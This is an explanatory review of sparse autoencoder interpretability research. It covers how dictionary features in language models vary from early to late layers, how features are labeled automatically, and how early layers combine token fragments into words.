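# How Sparse Dictionary Features Change with Layer Depth

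## Layers, sparse dictionaries and the claim about depth

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It works through a stack of layers, a dozen in some small models and more than sixty in some large ones, and at every layer the state of the computation is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A sparse dictionary rebuilds each list from a few units chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit stands for something a person can name, such as the word "die" in German text. They usually train one dictionary per layer, and a common summary of the results is that units in early layers respond to words and syntax, units in middle layers to abstract concepts that hold across languages, and units in late layers to the word the model is about to produce. Whether this summary is right depends partly on the models and partly on the dictionaries.

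### From tokens to predictions

Before a model can process a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words and word fragments from a fixed list. "Trending" may become "Trend" and "ing". An embedding matrix then supplies a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 entries. At this point, the token "ing" has the same vector in every word that contains it.

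The vector now goes through the layers, each of which has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer *l*

x(l) = x(l − 1) + attention output(l) + MLP output(l)

This running sum is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, and notes that a single block typically contributes a small fraction of it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the list, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities.

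Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, whatever layer 3 writes is still present at layer 20 unless a later block cancels or overwrites it. A dictionary for the residual stream at layer 20 may therefore contain features that arose much earlier, while a dictionary for the MLP output at layer 20 covers only what that block adds. Results for layer 20 can differ between two studies just because one used the residual stream and the other used the MLP output.

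Layer numbers are also hard to compare across models. Lieberum and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 12 in Gemma 2 2B is the thirteenth of 26 layers, halfway through the model. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so under the same numbering it has no layer 12. Relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total number of layers, is the safer measure.

### More features than dimensions

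Interpreting a network one neuron at a time often fails because a neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons and each feature has its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons.

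A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold more than 4,096 features because, although at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, far more can be nearly so. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) placed 32,768 random directions in such a space and found that the closest pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. With 131,072 directions, it was 0.10. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other a little, but the interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. That is a reasonable assumption for text, because unrelated subjects such as Brexit and chess records seldom appear in the same passage.

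The hypothesis has known exceptions. He et al. cite work on features that do not lie along single directions, but still treat superposition as a useful framework. Bricken et al. take no position on whether models really consist of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. If features are only a convenient description, a change in features from layer to layer may partly be a change in what the description can capture.

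### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual sparse dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a layer of mostly inactive units. Take an activation x with n entries and a dictionary of M units, where M is much larger than n. The encoder and the decoder are

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each unit, or latent, has an encoder direction, which is a row of W_enc, and a decoder direction, which is a column of W_dec. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each encoder direction, adds a bias, and applies the function σ, which sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then sums the decoder directions of the active latents, each scaled by that latent's activation. Lieberum and colleagues use the word "feature" only for a property that the language model is supposed to represent. The distinction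 matters because a latent may not correspond to any such property.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its price. The main variants differ in σ and in S:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero, and S is the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty). Bricken and colleagues used this form. Its drawback is that the penalty also shrinks activations that ought to be large.
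- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it because it fixes the number of active latents directly, and the penalty can go.
- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold. A value above the threshold passes unchanged and a value below it becomes zero, while S counts the active latents. The number of active latents can then vary from token to token. A count does not change smoothly as a threshold moves, so training has to rely on an approximate gradient.

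A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be x = (2.6, 3.0, 4.0, 1.0), let the dictionary have eight latents, and let the decoder bias be zero. Suppose the encoder, before σ, gives 5, 2, 1 and 0.3 for four of the latents and negative values for the others. ReLU leaves four latents active. TopK with k = 3 drops the weakest, and so does JumpReLU if every threshold is 0.5. If the three survivors have the decoder directions (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), the reconstruction is

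5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) = (2.6, 3.0, 4.0, 0.8)

The sum misses the last entry by 0.2, a squared error of 0.04. If the first latent fires in texts about rivers, the second on the token "bank", and the third where a comma is likely to come next, they turn four unreadable numbers into a short description of the token, its subject and the probable continuation. In the smaller Llama Scope dictionaries, the vector has 4,096 entries and the sum runs over 32,768 latents, of which about 50 are active.

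L0 is the average number of active latents per token. In the toy case, it would be 3 if every token had as many active latents as this one. L0 measures only sparsity. Researchers judge reconstruction quality separately, by how much variance the reconstruction leaves unexplained and how much it worsens the model's predictions.

A dead latent never fires on a large sample of text, but the sample size used to define it varies. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it does not fire over 10 million tokens. He and colleagues call a latent inactive after 100,000 tokens without firing, and consider it satisfactory for about 10% of latents to be inactive. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would normally count as inactive under He and colleagues' rule but not as dead under Gao and colleagues' rule. A dense latent fires on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10%. He and colleagues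 tried to keep dense latents below 2% of each dictionary.

Arguments about late layers often use the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector, such as a latent's decoder direction, by the output matrix and lists the tokens the vector would promote or suppress. The calculation skips every layer in between, which loses little for a latent in the last layer. But if the latent is in layer 2 of 32, thirty later layers may still transform what it adds.

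### The claim in three parts

The division of layers into early, middle and late is older than these dictionaries. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set it out in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), a study of single neurons. They changed the activation function inside the MLP blocks to make neurons easier to interpret, then browsed through models with 16 to 64 layers.

In the early layers, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that join fragments into words, which they called "de-tokenization". One fires on "ing" when "Trend" comes before it. Three others respond to "die", one only in German, one only in Dutch and one only in Afrikaans. The middle layers had more abstract neurons, including one that fires on numbers only when they count people. Late neurons often split words back into fragments. One in the last layer fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write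 "stragglers" piece by piece.

Elhage and colleagues based this pattern on a good deal of looking at neurons and very little counting, and they called it very preliminary. Their controlled experiment, in which raters judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from, measured whether a neuron had a recognisable meaning, not which kinds of neuron occur at which depth. They later grew more pessimistic even about that measure, since a neuron can look coherent when it fires strongly and respond to other things when it fires weakly. They had made almost no progress with early MLP neurons in ordinary models, so the early part of the pattern came from the modified models. Their summary of the middle layers mentions abstraction but not languages, which the common summary adds.

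*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) later proposed a different division into four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. The first matches Elhage's early layers, while the last two split the work on the output. The paper also discusses the iterative inference hypothesis, under which each layer moves the vector slightly closer to a good prediction. If this gradual process fully explained how the layers work, there would be no natural boundaries between stages.

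To be testable, the common summary has to come apart into separate statements:

1. Early: latents in the first layers depend mainly on the current token and its near neighbours. A rule that uses only the last few tokens should then predict when they fire, and such rules should do worse as depth increases.
2. Middle: latents that fire on the same idea in different wordings or different languages make up a larger share of the dictionary in the middle of the stack than at either end.
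3. Late: for latents in the last layers, the tokens they make more likely are a better description than the text that activates them. The logit lens should return a short list of related tokens, and removing the latent should make those tokens less probable.

These statements are about proportions, so a single multilingual latent in layer 2 doesn't refute them, and a few striking examples from layer 20 are only weak support. Each could also be false even if the others are true. The statement about middle layers needs the most evidence because it requires a rise followed by a fall, and evidence from one half of the model can show only one of these. In the late layers, the logit lens becomes more accurate towards the output simply because fewer layers remain, so a cleaner list of tokens there is not by itself evidence that the latents have a different function.

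### Dictionaries for every layer

Testing any of this requires dictionaries from many layers of one model, all trained in the same way. The best-known feature sets do not provide them. Anthropic's features for Claude 3 Sonnet came from the residual stream at the middle layer, and OpenAI's features for GPT-4 came from the residual stream at a layer five sixths of the way through, according to a comparison by He and colleagues. The features of Bricken and colleagues came from a model with only one layer.

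Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a layer near the end that would contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. In early trials on GPT-2 small, the last layer had given qualitatively worse results than layer 8. A version of the late statement therefore influenced their choice of layer. The choice was sensible, but the features found there can hardly serve as independent evidence for the division.

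Studies often rely on single layers largely because training dictionaries for every layer takes so much computation. Gemma Scope, released by Google DeepMind in 2024, took more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Its main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total, and including versions at different sparsity levels brings the number of dictionaries to more than 2,000. Llama Scope followed in the same year with 256 dictionaries, made up of four kinds in two sizes at each of 32 layers. Of these, 64 are transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input.

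*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to five sizes of Gemma 3 and added some dictionaries that span several layers. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token. He, Wang and colleagues trained a suite on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and promised to release its weights later.

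| Suite | Models and layers | Sites | Type | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, by Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (all 26) and 9B (all 42); three of 46 layers in 27B | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output; residual stream only in 27B | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope, by He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (all 32) | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output, transcoder | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training | 32,000 and 128,000 |
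| Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B (all layers) | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output, transcoder | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models (all layers, from 24 to 64) | Residual stream | TopK | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, by He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B (all layers); layers 0 to 8 of 8B | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output; residual stream only in 8B | JumpReLU | 16,000 and 65,000 (for 1.7B) |

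The largest dictionaries exist only at selected depths. For Gemma 2, these are roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, so a comparison of layers at the greatest dictionary width has only three points, none near the first or last layer.

Comparing suites takes more care than the table suggests. For example, Lieberum and colleagues record "attention output" before the attention block's final matrix, whereas the Qwen3-Instruct suite records it after. A decoder direction from Lieberum and colleagues' suite must therefore be multiplied by that matrix for a logit lens to give meaningful results.

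The suites also leave out different data. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both Gemma suites and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, while Qwen-Scope drops very large activations without specifying the exact cut-off. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the vector at the first position is more than ten times as long as the others, except in the earliest layers and the last one. Keeping or dropping that position therefore changes the data from the middle layers more than the data from either end of the model.

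Dictionaries also differ in their training text. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that their training text was predominantly English, and their dictionaries did worst on a multilingual collection. The number of multilingual latents found in these dictionaries therefore probably depends on the training text as well as on the model.

Within one suite most of these differences disappear, and a researcher can count how many latents of each kind every layer has. Following a given feature from layer to layer is harder because each dictionary starts from its own random initial values, so latent 500 at layer 12 has no connection with latent 500 at layer 13. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed comparing residual-stream features across layers as an open problem, asking whether there are persistent features that one can "match up" between neighbouring layers. McDougall and colleagues listed it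 again in 2025 and also asked whether dictionaries that span several layers could help.

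## What text activates features at each depth

To count the latents of each kind in a layer, researchers must first determine what each latent responds to. They usually run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent, and describe what those passages have in common. Elhage and colleagues did this by eye for single neurons. Even the smallest residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B together have more than 400,000 latents, so researchers now use a language model to write the descriptions.

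### How a language model describes a latent

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for this job and ran it on dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It has three steps:

1. Collect. They ran 10 million tokens of general text through the model in passages of 256 tokens and recorded where each latent fired.
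2. Describe. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with marks around the activating tokens and a list of activation strengths. The model wrote a short description of the pattern.
3. Score. They gave a language model the description and a set of excerpts, half of which activate the latent, and asked it to tell the two halves apart.

A latent's description can be scored in several ways. In detection, the scorer uses the description to judge whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. A description that names the right token but ignores the context can score well in fuzzing and worse in detection. Guessing is right about half the time in either test. Of the automatic scores, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation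 of 0.69.

In the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with 131,000 latents, about 15% of the latents never fired on the 10 million tokens, so the pipeline gave them no description. Paulo and colleagues also expect poor descriptions for latents that depend on more than 32 tokens of context. If such latents are more common in deep layers, the method will miss abstraction in the layers where the common summary predicts it.

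### One model from the first layer to the last

Two studies give examples from the same residual-stream dictionaries, the Gemma Scope set for Gemma 2 2B with 16,000 latents per layer. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod drew five latents at random from each of five layers and used their automatic labels to ask whether word meanings break down into parts. In *From Input to Output* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues built an agent, a language model that runs its own experiments, to describe latents and test the descriptions. Their examples are illustrations, not a random sample.

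| Layer (0 to 25) | Labels in Grindrod's sample | Examples from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Salt; roofs; bonuses and rewards; air conditioning | Forms of "progress"; the word "alone" |
| 5 or 6 | The phrase "working on"; sports injuries; the "namespace" keyword in code | Trucks; the code keyword "endforeach" |
| 12 | Family relationships; diseases; conditional statements in code | Tourism; currencies |
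| 18 or 20 | Visual attention; pleas for help; legal citations | The phrase "get it right"; Italian "nel" and "nella" |
| 24 or 25 | Mystical experiences; video compression; pilots' credentials | Construction materials; eligibility for programmes |

Liu and colleagues inspected their latents, without counting how many were of each kind, and described a progression much like the common summary. Layer 0 often had latents for word fragments, capital letters, punctuation and word forms, layer 6 had latents for associations between words, and layer 18 had many latents with what they call deep semantic content.

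Grindrod's labels hardly show this progression. The late labels are more elaborate, but early labels such as salt and air conditioning name topics just as much as late ones such as diseases do. If the first layers respond to tokens, it is unclear why their features have topic labels.

A label such as "references to salt in various contexts" probably can't show whether a latent responds to a word or to an idea. At layer 0, the vector has passed through only one attention block and one MLP block, so a latent with this label probably fires on the token "salt". The label would still be accurate, because all the excerpts would mention salt. Testing whether the latent tracks the idea would require a passage about seasoning or brine that never uses the word.

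### Where the labels go wrong

The instructions to the describing model add to the problem. Paulo and colleagues told the model, "Don't focus on giving examples of important tokens". In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked for a shared topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, and told the model not to search for a trigger token. They did this because they were comparing dictionaries that encode whole passages. But a model given these instructions will produce topics at every depth, so its labels will understate any real change from layer to layer.

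Grindrod discusses a latent from the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. Its automatic label describes physical actions that involve force or effort, and its strongest examples are phrases such as "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared". Grindrod suggests that the latent fires on verbs that take a body part as an argument, which is a grammatical pattern rather than a topic.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels by having a model write text to fit them and checking whether the latent fired. The public website Neuronpedia had labeled a latent at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B as being about coding syntax and web development. Text written to fit that label didn't activate the latent, but text about the core library of the Dart programming language activated it at 136, well above its highest recorded value. At layer 20, halfway through the same model, another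 latent fired on text containing HTML superscript tags but not on text about HTML tags in general, which makes it about as literal as the latents at layer 0.

The incorrect labels are too broad, whether they name a subject or a part of speech. For example, at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 described a latent as firing on third-person verbs that end in "-s", but the latent fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

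Choosing only the strongest examples can cause a different error by making a latent look purer than it is, at any layer. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based on the top activations with descriptions based on a sample from the whole activation range. The top activations gave short, specific descriptions that worked well for ruling out text that doesn't activate the latent but often missed weaker activations. Accuracy fell fastest in the lowest tenths of the range. Sampling evenly from every tenth reduced this problem but sometimes gave descriptions too broad to be informative.

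A high description score doesn't guarantee that a latent will fire reliably on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) presents eight latents whose descriptions scored above 0.9, although none of them fired on the newly generated passages. For three of the eight, the passages may be at fault because they began immediately with the triggering text. The paper also presents latents with low description scores that fire reliably on new text and look quite interpretable to a human reader.

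### Matching latents to tokens and pairs

Researchers can avoid using labels by feeding the model very short inputs and recording which latents fire. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) did this for GPT-2 small, mainly with a public dictionary for the residual stream at layer 8 of 12. They placed each vocabulary token directly after the start-of-text marker so that no other word could contribute to the activations.

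Dooms and Wilhelm found that single tokens activated 76% of the latents. They also predicted which tokens should activate each latent. Among the latents that single tokens activate, the prediction matched the token with the strongest activation for 39% and at least one activating token for 66%. Overall, they estimate that between 35% and 45% of the latents mostly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs, with some latents in both groups.

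Cutting the input down to its last three tokens left the model's own vectors close to those from the full text throughout the network, so a dictionary has a lot of very local information to reconstruct. Still, a minority of the layer 8 latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents looked more semantic on inspection.

Dooms and Wilhelm observe that single tokens matter most in early layers and pairs in later ones, but they don't report the share for each layer. A truncation test gives firmer support. For each latent, they took the passage with the strongest activation and kept only its last token, then the last two, and so on until the latent fired. At layer 5, a few tokens were always enough. At layer 10, some latents needed longer stretches. This matches the early part of the common summary, though the test covers just two layers of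 one small model.

The same study also has evidence against a clean division. Even in the last layer, a large share of the model's vectors were closer to the vector for their own final token than to the vector for any other token. The residual stream makes this likely, since it starts from the token's own embedding. When Dooms and Wilhelm labelled the first 21 latents at layer 8 by hand, 13 stood for a single token, such as "Pier" or "told", or for a small set of tokens, such as numbers.

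*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, an exploratory post about the second half of GPT-2 small, describes similar latents. One fires on "+", "=" and "^" regardless of the surrounding text, and another fires on the bracket and colon that end a Python function's first line. The post used 70 short texts, and LessWrong automatically rejected it under the forum's policy on machine-written work, so its findings deserve little weight.

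Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, shows a related pattern. Liu and colleagues fed it each of 255,994 tokens alone and let their agent request more context. The agent requested none for 95 of 100 latents, drawn from layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. All five exceptions were at layer 18. One of them did not fire on any token alone, but it fired on 39 tokens when they followed the word "Despite", including "flawless" and "soundness". For another layer 18 latent, Neuronpedia's 45 examples mostly showed the English word "the" and missed "nella" and other Italian forms, which the single-token scan found.

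The final descriptions from this method scored 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for descriptions that started from ordinary text. The score combines how often matching text activates a latent with how often near misses do not. Isolated tokens are therefore a surprisingly good guide to latents, even when most of the sample comes from beyond the first layer. But these scores are averages over five layers, so they don't show how quickly isolated tokens become a worse guide with depth.

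Some of these token latents may reflect how the dictionary was trained rather than the model itself. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute much of the effect to the training text, in which some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others. A dictionary can easily lower its error by memorising the common ones. They therefore gave the decoder a separate vector for every token, so that the latents no longer had to reconstruct that token. Fewer than 5% of the latents in the new dictionaries fired strongly on any single token. In a blind rating of 20 latents per dictionary, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average for TopK dictionaries rose from 1.7 to 3.0.

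Both kinds of dictionary came from layer 8 of the same model. Twenty latents is a small sample, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary. But the drop in token latents is too large to ignore, so the share of token latents at a given depth depends partly on how the dictionary was trained.

### A census of concepts

The middle part of the common summary needs a rule for separating concepts from surface patterns. Wang and colleagues wrote one. They drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and showed a language model ten strongly activating passages for each latent, all from different documents. The judge knew neither the type of dictionary nor the activation values. It chose one of three levels:

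- Level 0: no reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages.
- Level 1: a single surface rule explains at least eight. Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, markup, punctuation and local syntax.
- Level 2: one coherent meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six.

A latent counted as a concept only if it reached level 2 and no surface rule was sufficient on its own. Related words could appear in the passages without disqualifying it.

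In an ordinary token-level dictionary with 65,536 latents for layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, 17.2% of the latents passed. A second token-level design, which encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar codes, did no better. When Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary on activations averaged over spans of 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8% of its latents passed.

The remaining 83% of the ordinary dictionary includes latents for which the judge found no rule, so not all of it is surface pattern. A latent for one famous person or place might also fail the test, although many readers would call that a concept. Since the judge saw only strong activations, the problem with weak ones remains.

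The larger problem for the question of depth is that Wang and colleagues tested only one layer. The 17.2% share at layer 21 could be a peak, part of a rise or fall across layers, or the same as at every other layer. Running this census at every layer would directly test the middle claim.

### Interpretability scores by layer

Studies have scored feature descriptions at several depths. Early work used simulation, in which a language model predicts how strongly a latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. According to Paulo and colleagues, studies such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) limited the computation by testing on a mixture of the most strongly activating examples and random text, which biases the score towards the strongest activations.

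Using their own scoring methods, which take less compute, Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the earliest layers and roughly constant scores after the first few. Later studies found different patterns. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that uses contrasting texts, compared layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 and found the best scores at layers 10 and 15. *SAEExplainer*, by He and colleagues, compared five depths of Gemma 2 9B. Scores peaked at 30% of the depth and dipped at 50%, which would make features in the middle layer harder to describe than those at the neighbouring depths tested.

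Layer 0 ranked highest in the September 2026 results from Liu and colleagues, who tested 50 latents at each of five layers in Gemma 2 2B. They measured coverage, the share of matching texts that activate the latent, and rejection, the share of near misses that do not.

| Layer | Coverage, first draft | Rejection, first draft | Coverage, final | Rejection, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
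| 6 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 18 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Paulo and colleagues found the first layer the hardest to describe, while Liu and colleagues found it the easiest. The studies used different models and scoring rules, but the difference in prompts may matter most. Paulo and colleagues steered their describer away from individual tokens, whereas Liu and colleagues supplied the activating tokens and asked for explicit exclusions. If layer 0 latents mostly fire on particular tokens, the first prompt would describe them badly and the second would describe them well. In a sentence that Paulo and colleagues annotated, one layer 0 latent has a sprawling label about nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, with a fuzzing score of only 0.56.

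This explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which attributes most of the variance in automated interpretability scores to pipeline choices. Comparing layers within one study is therefore much safer than comparing layer 5 in one study with layer 20 in another.

Even within a study, a score measures how well a description predicts activity, not what kind of description it is. A latent for the word "the" and a latent for irony could both score 0.95, so a flat curve is equally compatible with the common summary and its opposite. The rejection column for first drafts is more useful. It falls from 0.94 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 24, which suggests that a simple description covers too much when the latent is deep. This modestly supports the claim that simple rules work best in early layers. The near recovery after revision suggests that deep latents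 do have describable triggers but need more careful descriptions.

### Latents with no simple trigger

Some latents are hard to describe from the text that activates them, however good the describer is. Paulo and colleagues found one at layer 32 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, and those places have little else in common. Its detection score was about 0.6. A describer who sees only the activating text would have to work out what the model is about to predict, although the latent's effect on the output is plain.

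A clear trigger can also mislead readers about what a latent does. Liu and colleagues could describe 215 latents well from both the input and output sides, and found that 70.7% of them had different meanings on the two sides. For example, the tourism latent at layer 12 promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu.

Activating text alone therefore cannot establish the common summary's claim that late latents are better described by the output. It can still count against the stronger claim that they are little more than predictions of the next token. If they were, the text that activates them should be hard to describe, yet the final descriptions at layer 24 of 26 scored nearly as well on activating text as those at layer 0.

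## How early layers assemble words from tokens

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which the Llama 2 7B tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens means north or east, so the layers have to build the word's meaning by combining them. Elhage and colleagues thought they had found neurons that help with this, such as one that fires on "ing" after "Trend". Whether an early-layer dictionary has latents for fragments or for whole words should depend partly on how quickly the model joins the fragments.

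When a word's tokens aren't joined, the model can fail to recognize the word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split "advanced", which Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, in two ways. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as after the intact word, including "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

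### The last fragment comes to stand for the word

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "n" cannot contain information from "astern". The last fragment is the first position where the model can combine all the fragments. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They split single-token words at random and compared the residual stream at the last fragment with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. From layer 8, the closest embedding was often that of the intact word, and at layer 15 this was true in more than 80% of cases.

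This comparison cannot work for a word like "Northeastern", which has no embedding of its own. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues copied the last fragment's vector into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the right word, fragment by fragment, in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. They suggest that these words may be missing from the model's inner lexicon, though the model might hold some of them in a form that this prompt cannot extract.

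Attention and MLP blocks both seem to help assemble words. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a word attends strongly to the word's earlier tokens, and this attention then drops by up to 90%. Kaplan and colleagues also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, which affected about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random MLP outputs made little difference.

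Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last fragment of a word or name, the probes' accuracy on both the current token and the ones before it fell quickly in the early layers, with no such drop at other tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm found that many vectors stay close to their own final token even in the last layer of a model. The two results may be compatible, because Dooms and Wilhelm averaged over ordinary text, where most tokens are probably not the last fragment of a longer word.

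The erasure is much clearer on average than for individual words. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the sequences that Llama 2 7B treats as units, they recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in their texts.

### Swapping block outputs between two words

A probe can find a word in a vector without showing which block put it there. Busigin and Pinter therefore used activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal result from one run of the model into another and watches what changes.

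As a standard for success, they used words that the tokenizer can write as a single token. Their pool for Llama 2 7B has 8,933 such words. They ran each word through the model both as one token and split into several, then took the cosine similarity between the two residual-stream vectors at layer 30, near the end of the model. They call this similarity canonicity, and it tracks the model's behaviour fairly well. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

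Then they built pairs of split words that share one fragment, where one split succeeds and the other fails. "Po" plus "or" reaches a similarity of 0.91 with the intact "poor", while "err" plus "or" reaches only 0.48 with "error". The patching goes as follows:

1. Run "po" plus "or" and save the output of one block at the position of "or".
2. Run "err" plus "or", and replace the output of the same block at the same position with the saved one.
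3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the vector at layer 30 with the one for the intact "poor".

If the second run now ends up closer to "poor", the block's output contained information about which word to build. Busigin and Pinter report the share of the gap that the patch closes:

gap closed = (similarity after the patch − similarity without it) / (similarity in the successful run − similarity without the patch)

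Patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful run. This closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single block did. Patches before layer 1 had no effect.

Attention moves information between tokens in all text, so Busigin and Pinter tested whether the result was specific to split words. They patched pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", using a measure that also works for split words. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs and 50.8% for split words. A patch from an unrelated split word closed only 8%, so the attention output must carry something specific to "po".

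These pairs cannot isolate the MLP's effect, because its input includes attention's output. Busigin and Pinter separated the effects of attention and the MLP using pairs that share the first fragment, such as "fo" plus "lder" (0.94) and "fo" plus "od" (0.51). Attention brings almost the same information from "fo" in both runs. Patching the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

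"Poor" comes together in two steps:

- Attention: in layer 1, a few attention heads (the units that work in parallel inside an attention block) read from the position of "po" and add a signal to the vector at "or". Three of the 32 heads account for most of the effect. Across all words, their signal points only very slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053.
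- MLP: the MLP block combines this signal with the vector for "or", and its output gives later layers enough to build something close to the intact "poor". When Busigin and Pinter removed this output, the average similarity for successful splits fell from 0.95 to 0.78.

Layer 1 is only part of the process. Removing the MLP output of layer 0 did about as much damage, and patching the full residual stream, instead of one block's output, did not close 80% of the gap until layer 2. Longer words took more layers, reaching the 80% mark at layer 5 with three fragments and at layer 6 with six. The middle fragments pass information along, and corrupting all of them at once lowered the similarity by up to 21% in five-fragment words.

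Busigin and Pinter's layer 2 is much earlier than Kaplan and colleagues' layer 8, although both studies split single-token words in the same model. The results probably differ because Kaplan and colleagues required the vector to already resemble the word's embedding, whereas Busigin and Pinter required only that later layers could identify the word from it. At layer 2, the vector may therefore contain everything needed to identify "poor" without yet having a direction that represents "poor".

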